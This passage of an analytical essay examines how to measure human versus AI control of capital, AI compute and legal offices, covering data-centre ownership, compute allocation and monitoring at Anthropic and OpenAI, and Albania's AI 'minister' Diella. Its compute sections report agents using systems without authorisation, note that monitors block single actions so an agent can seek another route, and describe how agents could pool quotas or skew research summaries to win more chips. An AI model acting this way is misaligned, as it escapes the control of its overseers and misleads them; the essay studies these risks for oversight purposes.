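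AI systems might accumulate little even if the law let them own property. Millidge notes that industrialists got good terms from landowners because few people had the industrialists' skills and many landowners had land to rent. AI systems could be in the opposite position. If copies of a capable system were cheap, competition among them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save. People would start with all the wealth, and the AI systems would have no obvious way to catch up.

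One reader of Millidge's essay argued that people would also keep most of their capital if AI systems could be made to serve them as well as independent AI systems served themselves, because people would then have advisers and managers as capable as any competitor's. The reader's historical comparison was that the aristocracy would have done much better if a proportion of industrialists equal to its share of capital had worked only to enrich it.

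These are good reasons to expect a high human-held share, but only the last is also a reason to expect humans to direct that capital. An AI manager that can't own the 40 may still be able to spend it. It could buy chips to run more copies of itself, or trade with other AI-run firms on terms that suit its own aims. The company's accounts would still record human-owned assets. A ban on AI ownership would therefore not prevent humans from losing influence, but it would remove the main way that loss could lower the share.

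Some people want to lift the ban. Salib and Goldstein, like Assadi, think this would make humans or their property safer. Others argue on moral grounds that an entity with complex preferences and the ability to plan its own life shouldn't lose the right to own things merely because it isn't biological. Parents accept that their children will grow up, become powerful and want different things, and these advocates see no reason to treat sufficiently sophisticated AI systems differently.

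Advocates of this view distinguish peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people own a shrinking share of a much larger economy and live better than before, as many descendants of aristocrats do. These advocates would not regard a falling human-held share as a sign of failure. A critic calls this position surrender in advance and doubts that AI systems in power would show people the same consideration. The disagreement is partly about values, so ownership data can't settle it.

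Lifting the ban would make a decline possible but not inevitable. AI systems would still need initial wealth, either from gifts or from work. Most people freed from slavery received little property and had to live on wages, and AI systems might begin the same way. Rules limiting the number of copies of AI systems would keep the systems' pay above their running costs. Such rules might make AI systems easier to supervise, but they would also help the systems save, so the human-held share would fall faster.

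### Would the share fall in time?

Sweden and Britain show that a group can lose wealth and power in either order. Swedish nobles' share of wealth had fallen to about 10% by 1850, but they kept their own house of parliament until the reform of 1865–66, so anyone following the wealth figures would have had years of warning. In Britain, the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Peers' wealth began its long decline about a decade later, partly because of taxes they could no longer block.

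An AI-run economy might follow the Swedish order if people gave AI systems property rights while they could still withdraw them. AI systems would have to save in accounts and companies that appear in official records, and keep following instructions as they did so. The human-held share would then start to fall while people could still raise taxes or change the law. Growth would also have to be slow enough for governments to respond. If half of the return leaked each year, the human-held share would halve in about 15 years at 10% growth, but in less than three if the economy doubled every year.

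The British order is more likely if AI systems take over decisions in human-owned firms while the law still bars them from owning anything. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* expects competition to have this effect. A government that had come to depend on AI-run firms might later, under pressure, grant AI systems the right to own property. The human-held share would begin to fall only then, after people had lost much of their influence. Without such a change in the law, it might never fall.

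Millidge expects people to lose control of companies early, but to keep their political power longer than their economic power, with governments continuing to pass some of the wealth on to them. If so, a fall in the human-held share would come too late to serve as a warning about losing control of companies, but perhaps early enough to serve as one about losing control of the state.

Even in the favourable cases, waiting for the share to reach 50% would be a mistake, because AI holders could use chains of companies to control far more than they owned, as the Van Sweringen brothers did with their railways.

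The human share of newly created capital would be a more sensitive measure. Suppose people own all 1,000 units of an economy's capital, which then grows by 100, and AI holders get half of the increase. People still own about 95% of the total but only 50% of the new capital. In a country that barred AIs from owning capital, both figures would stay at 100%. The earliest sign that they were about to fall might be a bill to lift the ban, and it would matter whether voters or AI-run firms had asked for it.

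## Who holds the world's AI compute?

Compute looks easier to count than capital. An AI agent might keep money in a crypto wallet that no register covers, but it can't run without chips, and the largest collections of chips fill buildings that satellites can photograph.

The 2024 policy paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for governments to pay attention to compute. The first is that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute, so building an advanced system takes a lot of it. The second is that chips are physical, and a chip doing one job can't do another at the same time, so people can identify, count and track chips and measure their performance fairly objectively. Researchers' skills are much harder to quantify.

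It makes sense to treat compute as a source of influence because, in Hart and Moore's terms, whoever can shut others out of the chips has power over everyone who needs them. The policy paper notes that this power is limited because many people can download a published model and run it on their own machines. A count of large data centres would miss that use.

It is often less clear whose chips they are, because a large data centre usually has several holders.

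### One data centre with several holders

The table lists what different parties can hold at a data centre, using a site in Abilene, Texas, as the example.

| Layer | What the holder has | Holder at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | The halls, the cooling and the on-site generators | A joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Loan | A right to repayment, usually secured on the property | Lenders led by JPMorgan |
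| Chips | The hardware itself | Oracle |
| Cloud service | The power to sell processing time | Oracle |
| Long contract | A right to use the processing time | OpenAI |
| Models | The software that runs on the chips | OpenAI |

Abilene is the main site of Stargate, which TechSpot describes as a $500 billion project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Even Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on the site, wrongly calls Stargate a federal government initiative in its press release *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025).

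In October 2024 the data-centre developer Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure formed a $3.4 billion joint venture to construct the first two buildings. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion loan. In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase, which brought the venture to $15 billion. The money pays for eight buildings with 32 data halls and 300 megawatts (MW) of on-site power generation, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). Lenders led by JPMorgan provided another $7.1 billion for this phase, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Lenders have therefore provided more than 60% of the $15 billion.

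The joint venture doesn't own the chips. The Decoder reports that Oracle, a software and cloud company, is leasing the site for 15 years and supplying the hardware, while Crusoe operates the facility. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot, and it rents them to OpenAI. The technology writer Siegler thinks OpenAI is probably paying the rent mainly with SoftBank's money.

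Three parties could each count the Abilene data centre as theirs, because a joint venture owns the 1.2-gigawatt (GW) campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI runs its models on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put Abilene's processing capacity in late 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so a survey that added up all three parties' answers would record 3 million. OpenAI reports its compute regardless of who owns it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, although it owns very little of the hardware it uses.

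Contracts also differ in how long they guarantee a tenant's access, and a table of tenants that ignored the terms would miss this difference. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, rents capacity at its Colossus data centres to the AI developer Anthropic. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in all, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore be sure of those chips for only three months, whereas Oracle has its building for 15 years.

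### Counting supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it stood on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. They classed a system as private if a company owned it and public if a government or university did. They classed it as mixed if it had owners of both kinds, or if it was a private project that got more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

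Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These country figures are based on where the machines are located, and their owners or users may be in other countries. A government can also rent time on a company's machines.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the capacity that fits its definition. For example, Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. They therefore avoid ranking individual companies, and warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the overall distribution.

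Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably higher than 80%. Suppose the dataset covered half of all public capacity but only a tenth of companies' capacity. Leaving out mixed systems, the recorded 80 units for companies and 15 for the public sector would then represent 800 and 30, and companies would own 96%. The shift towards companies is large enough that it would remain despite errors of this kind.

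The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. By late 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had about seven times as much processing capacity, according to Epoch AI.

### Counting who bought the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with estimates of all the AI chips sold and divides them among the buyers. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and has said that a handful of very large customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that half among those customers, then checks the result against what each company says it invested.

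Estimates of who holds the world's AI compute depend partly on judgement. For example, analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, the share of Meta's investment going to Nvidia would have fallen just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13%.

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that five "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that roughly three quarters of Google's capacity came from chips it designed itself.

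Chinese companies and smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave own part of the other 29%, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown. The share owned by states is especially unclear. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what the company calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, but companies seem to own most of these projects. The "China" category means buyers based in China, not the Chinese government. The data include smuggled chips only as a separate estimate that readers have to turn on.

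Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal tests and advises against using its figures to calculate a company's assets. If a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture, Epoch may credit all the capacity to the technology company. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's. These rules work for identifying which companies matter in AI, but measuring the human-held share would require the ownership details they leave out, because that share depends on who legally holds the compute.

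The largest holder of AI compute depends on whether compute is counted by owner or by user. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer in December 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was about 11% of the 16 million that Epoch AI guesses were running worldwide. OpenAI owned almost none of the compute it used. Of the five data centres with the most processing capacity in late 2026, Epoch AI lists only Meta's Prometheus as used solely by its owner.

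### Counting fans from space

A third dataset records individual data centres. Epoch AI finds them through news reports and permits, then examines satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Researchers count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove and, from that, how much power the computers draw. They check the estimate against permits for backup generators.

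By late 2026 the dataset covered 99 sites, which together had 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The method tends to miss sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

Someone could know almost exactly how much compute a site has without knowing whose it is, because satellite images don't show contracts. Epoch AI says that the arrangement between a cloud company and the developer renting from it is often secret, and that the owner of the chips is sometimes unclear too. In one table, Epoch AI projects that a site called QTS Cedar Rapids will be the world's largest in November 2027, with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, but the table lists neither an owner nor a user for it.

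### Chips, operations, megawatts and dollars

The simplest measure of compute is the number of chips, but a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's theoretical peak speed, in 8-bit calculations per second, by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiply by the number of chips. If Abilene has the 400,000 chips that Oracle planned to buy, each counts as about 2.5 H100s. The conversion is imperfect because chips with the same peak speed can differ in other ways, and one may suit a particular job better than another.

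A site's electrical power is easier to observe from outside and can be measured without knowing the type of chip. But the 1.2 GW that the Abilene site's owners advertise includes cooling and other overheads, while Epoch AI gives 824 MW for the computing equipment alone. A ranking that compared one site's total power with another's computing power would be meaningless.

The relative ranking of Abilene and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, depends on the unit. The power and capacity figures are Epoch AI's for late 2026, and the costs are calculated from its estimate of $38 billion per GW of computing power.

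| Unit | New Carlisle | Abilene | Larger site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 1,037 MW | 824 MW | New Carlisle |
| Processing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 818,000 | 1,019,000 | Abilene |
| Estimated cost | $39 billion | $31 billion | New Carlisle |

Abilene gets over 50% more processing capacity from each megawatt than Amazon's site, probably because it has recent Nvidia chips while Amazon installs chips of its own design. The ranking of the two sites is uncertain in both power and processing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and these two sites differ by less than that.

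The cost ranking adds no information, since the same price per gigawatt applies to both sites. Reported spending is also hard to use. The joint venture's $15 billion and Oracle's $40 billion total $55 billion for Abilene, far more than the table's $31 billion. Prices vary with the hardware and the buyer's negotiated terms, and announced budgets can differ from actual spending. A company that overpaid for its chips would also appear to hold more compute than it does.

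Processing capacity seems the best of these units for measuring influence, because it comes closest to what the AI systems can do with the chips. The choice of unit makes no difference while people hold all the compute. But suppose people owned 100,000 old chips and an entity with no human owner had 40,000 new ones, each 2.5 times as fast. The human-held share would be 71% by number of chips and 50% by processing capacity.

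### What a human-held share of compute would read

Today the human-held share of AI compute would be close to 100%, because the owners these datasets identify are companies, governments and universities, which people ultimately own or run as far as anyone knows. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, a narrower definition that did not count public and mixed systems as human-held would lower the share to about 80%, even if people owned every company entirely.

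None of these datasets records who ultimately owns the companies. To calculate the human-held share of compute, one would average the companies' human look-through shares, as for capital, but weight each company by its fraction of the world's compute. If a foundation without owners acquired 10% of a company that had a quarter of the world's compute, the human-held share would fall by 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points.

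Estimates of the human-held share of compute therefore depend on the same incomplete registers as estimates of the share of capital. If researchers could trace the five largest companies entirely to people but knew nothing about the other owners, the human-held share would lie between 71% and 100%. Private owners make tracing harder. At Abilene, researchers would have to find the investors in Blue Owl's funds to trace the buildings and Oracle's shareholders to trace the chips.

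Even better registers of chip ownership wouldn't show who rents the compute. If a company with no human owner rented all its compute from Amazon, the human-held share of chips would stay the same however much it rented, because Amazon would still own every chip. Measuring the human-held share of processing time separately would show the change, but that would require the rental contracts, which companies mostly keep secret.

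## Who decides what the compute is used for?

A company that owns or rents chips has the right to choose what runs on them. That choice consists of many smaller ones, and AI agents now make some of these.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Its executives reserve 40,000 for customers, 35,000 for training the next model, 20,000 for research and 5,000 for safety work. A research manager approves an experiment with a new training method. An agent gets 64 of the research chips overnight to run it, writes the code and decides what to try when something fails. An engineer or a monitoring program can stop the run at any time. Someone has to decide how to divide the compute, which experiments to run, how to use each allotment and when to stop. People could leave the choice of experiments and the use of each allotment entirely to agents and still direct the outcome, as long as they understood enough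 to divide the compute well and to know when to stop a run.

Nearly all the evidence about who decides how compute is used comes from the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most useful figures, but the two companies measure different things.

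### Dividing the compute

The companies say that people still decide how to divide the compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, conclude from public documents that people still set the overall direction. They also find that senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the major go or no-go decisions.

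Neither company appears to publish a full breakdown of its compute, but Anthropic has disclosed one part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research driven by AI systems, the figure was about 12%. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because it counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

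The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be smaller. If research used 30% of the total, for example, safety would get 1.8%. The figure also covers a single week, which may be unusual, and it doesn't show who chose it. Executives might have set a safety budget of 6%, or researchers and agents might have launched thousands of separate jobs that happened to add up to 6%.

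Outsiders have not confirmed the figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal research, with access to confidential data and staff. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the study was meant to include verifying how much compute went to safety, but this check was dropped midway.

Readers can't check much of the rest either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His explanation doesn't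 cover the dropped check.

An earlier promise from OpenAI was just as hard to verify. In July 2023 the company pledged to give a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and unnamed people familiar with the team told journalists that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much compute the team received.

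Even with good records, people could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Suppose it had 10,000 chips in mid-2023. The pledge could have meant 2,000 chips for all four years, or the same total amount of processing with most of it in the last year. A team that got very little in its first ten months would have a complaint under the first reading but not necessarily under the second. The company could also keep the promise while alignment work's share of its compute shrank, to 2% if it later had 100,000 chips.

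To verify a safety share, an outsider would need records of individual computing jobs and a rule for sorting them into safety and capability. Some work fits both categories. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. If such work used a tenth of research compute, counting it as safety instead of capability would raise Anthropic's safety share from 6% to 16%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its staff. These evaluators might be able to check both the records and the rule.

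### Choosing the experiments

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, "collaborates", where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. It based the estimate on internal work records, including Slack messages.

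A person still requests the work that Claude leads, so the 26% figure does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research topics. But Pistillo and colleagues suggest that people plausibly no longer make the detailed decisions about how to reach the goal. In one Anthropic project they describe, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

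The average also doesn't show how AI-led tasks are distributed across projects. At one company, Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, so that a person regularly takes the results and decides what comes next. At another, it might lead every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. Both companies would report about 25%, but the second would have whole lines of research in which no person made a detailed choice.

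OpenAI instead counts agent workdays, each of which is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves. In November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday, as Pistillo and colleagues report from a company post, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The August figure does not amount to three additional researchers for each human one, although Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it could sound that way. Agents can spend hours on an approach that fails, and they still need help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

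OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by research phase, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. This fits the company's statement that people set the priorities, but the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes decisions. An agent might write 5,000 lines of code to run an experiment and one sentence recommending the next experiment. If researchers nearly always accepted such recommendations, the agent would have a lot of real authority over the research programme, and almost none of it would appear in this measure.

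METR provides some outside evidence, but only about Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that most of the recent speed-up in development comes from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and Pistillo and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to expect further delegation to AI. Without the waiting, each session could do up to five times as much in the same period. But agents also need chips to run experiments. If the chips were already busy, five times as many proposals would mostly lengthen the queue, and somebody would have to choose which ones to run. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important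 limit as other bottlenecks ease, which could make choosing experiments more valuable just as agents get better at it.

### What agents do with their allotment

Agents have the most freedom once they have a task and the compute for it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for people to approve individually.

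Software does most of the checking. Mint reports that one automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second monitor reads transcripts of agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how much agent activity people review. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the second monitor flags one or two in every thousand. If 100,000 flags are 0.2% of the total, there are 50 million transcripts a week, and if they are 0.1%, there are 100 million. The share that people review is therefore between

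$$\frac{50}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.00005\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%$$

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' task records were sent for human review. These estimates rely on what each company chose to disclose, and they cover different systems. Anthropic's figures also seem hard to reconcile with one another. A billion decisions in August would mean only about two to five per transcript, which is surprisingly few for agents that work in many steps. The two monitors may count different activity. But even with a tenth as many transcripts, people would have reviewed at most 0.001% of them.

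The tiny percentages cover only dedicated safety review, and people may still check the rest in other ways. A researcher who asks an agent to fix a program will usually see whether it works, and at AL4 people are supposed to approve the results. But she may never read the steps the agent took, and a program that works can still contain something she didn't ask for.

Whether 50 reviews a week are enough depends on how well the monitors choose what people review. If five transcripts a week showed serious misconduct and the monitors ranked all five near the top, people would see every one. If the monitors didn't recognise the misconduct, reading 5,000 more of their flags would probably not help. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the human review step or the automated summaries that come before it. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the reviewers directly.

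### Who can stop an agent

In 2026, agents at leading AI companies used company systems in ways they weren't authorised to. OpenAI's response shows that people there could still cut off agents' access to compute. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The compute going to this kind of training fell sharply.

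On 7 August OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total beforehand, and the total fell by only about 2%.

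This is some of the best available evidence that humans direct how compute is used, because people changed their minds about a model and the allocation changed within days. It also shows that restricting one model may have little effect on total compute use. OpenAI describes researchers finding other uses for the chips that the new rules freed.

Stopping a run can take longer than noticing a problem. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. One reason to let software intervene first is that agents can do a great deal in that time. Anthropic's automated monitor made at least 21,000 blocks in August, compared with roughly 220 human safety reviews. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that such monitors generally block single actions,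 so an agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing.

Halting a whole line of development is a bigger decision, and it can depend on how a company judges its own warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so the disagreement was not simply a result of METR knowing less.

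Companies also haven't fully specified which decisions they will keep for people. Anthropic has told investors it is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but has not told them which ones.

### What governments can decide

A government can affect how much compute exists, and where, without owning any of it. It can refuse planning permission for a data centre, delay its connection to the electricity grid, tax it or restrict exports of chips. These powers still leave companies free to decide what to run on their compute.

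American law also gives the government some say over use. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other customers' orders. That power could plausibly cover orders for processing time, though no president appears to have used it that way. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the same act to make AI developers report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

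The government would find it harder to take over a data centre. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. Congress could authorise a seizure of compute, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

Two bills from July 2026 would create more direct powers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give emergency authority to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the secretary of homeland security. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. That power concerns models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that a company uses only for its own research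 in another country.

Governments that wanted to slow AI research would have to choose carefully what to restrict. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would limit the growth of compute for hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI developers, but a developer could still move its existing chips from serving customers to research. An order aimed at one model could be too narrow, because the company might switch the chips to another model, as OpenAI did in August.

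A more precise order, such as one limiting how much compute agents may use for research without human approval, would require officials to know what runs on the chips. They can't learn this from satellite images or ownership records, and companies mostly decide what to disclose. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI systems, and laws requiring more transparency. Inspectors would still need to understand a company's records of the jobs it ran well enough to notice misleading labels.

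### Budgets, quotas and shutdown rights

Agents can do a large amount of unsupervised work without controlling the compute they use. A scientist with a research grant can choose her own experiments and make thousands of decisions that nobody checks, but she can't spend more than the grant, and the funder decides whether to renew it. An agent with 64 chips for one night is in a similar position. If a company let agents choose freely how to use 5% of its compute, they could waste at most that 5%, and the executives could cut the share to zero the following week. A harmful experiment could still do damage well beyond the compute it used.

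The other limits on agents don't depend on reading their transcripts either. Agents can't legally own chips or sign a contract to rent them, so they normally need a person's or a company's account to get more compute. People can also turn off a data centre without understanding the software running in it.

A quota limits an agent only if the agent can't raise it or use somebody else's. Small quotas can also add up. If each of 30,000 agents could use eight chips without approval, together they could use 240,000, and a group that coordinated could run experiments far larger than anyone had meant to allow. A company could prevent this by capping the total as well as each agent's share. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much compute its agents can allocate without approval.

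Agents can also influence a budget they have no authority to set. When executives divide up next year's compute, they will look at which lines of research have produced good results. Agents will have run many of the experiments and written many of the summaries. An agent that consistently made one approach look more promising than it was could get that approach more chips without exceeding its own quota.

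## What does it show that humans hold the legal offices?

People hold nearly all legal offices, because in many places the law requires it. The human-held share of offices is therefore the easiest of the three to estimate, but it could stay near 100% no matter how many decisions AI took over.

### Offices reserved for people

The Delaware Code requires every member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person", meaning a human being rather than another company. Many large companies register in Delaware, so this clause alone covers a large part of American business. Nevada has the same rule for directors and extends it to officers, who run a company from day to day.

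Britain is less strict than Delaware. The *Companies Act 2006* requires only one human director and lets companies fill the other seats. Legislators voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but the ban has not taken effect, according to Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*. A British board could therefore consist of one person and nine companies. If none of the nine had a human owner, people would hold only 10% of the seats. Under current law, the human share could fall this way in Britain but not in Delaware.

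Constitutions rarely mention machines, but their minimum ages, citizenship requirements and oaths of office make sense only for people. Some newer laws exclude machines explicitly. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a Delaware act, in force since April 2026, that bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from being licensed as doctors or nurses.

An indicator can't track change if the law fixes its value. In a country with a voting age of 18, election statistics show no voters under 18, however interested teenagers are in politics. Delaware law likewise requires company directors to be human, so the share of human directors there doesn't indicate who makes the companies' decisions.

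The share could reflect a change in the law itself, and Delaware is considering one. A June 2026 draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage its daily business, and the company could own property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would only drive such companies offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both back the plan. Nay's company leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

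People would keep a good deal of power over these companies. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which ones to admit. Each applicant would have to swear that it could terminate its agent, and the trial would end after 30 months. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that applicants could ask for exemptions from Delaware's regulations, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law.

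If the bill passed, a count of who manages each company would include AI agents for the first time. But it would still count ordinary companies as human-managed when their human directors approve whatever an AI system recommends, and thousands of such companies might matter much more than a dozen AICs that officials can shut down.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Its task was to fight corruption in how the state awards contracts to companies. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

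Diella never legally became a minister. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama and his cabinet in separate decrees, both of which made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), 39 opposition lawmakers argued that this created a new ministry with no basis in the constitution or existing law.

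The Constitutional Court rejected the lawmakers' request on 8 October 2026. It held that the decrees were not general rules it could review, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other institutions. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) summarises the full reasons, published on 9 November, in which the Court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The Court said that responsibility for anything done through an AI system remains with the official or body that has the legal power to do it. Two judges dissented because they thought that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

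The majority's reasoning shows why a count of ministers can't detect AI influence. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that the eligibility rules for ministers don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. An AI system could therefore do all of a minister's work without appearing in the count, because a person would still hold the office.

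Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders so far. ABC Color reports that in September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. By then, prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at the state agency that runs Diella, though there was no sign that anyone had used Diella for it. ABC Color also reports that no specific person was ever made legally responsible for Diella's decisions. But the decrees name Rama as responsible for the system's operation, and on the Court's reasoning the official who signs a contract would answer for it.

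The government's current plans would give Diella a large role but no office. In a speech published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices, and the examination and evaluation of bids. He said it would also give officials a file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. According to the agency's summary of the speech, decision-making will "remain human". *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that a second system, Gjoni, will join Diella, and that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

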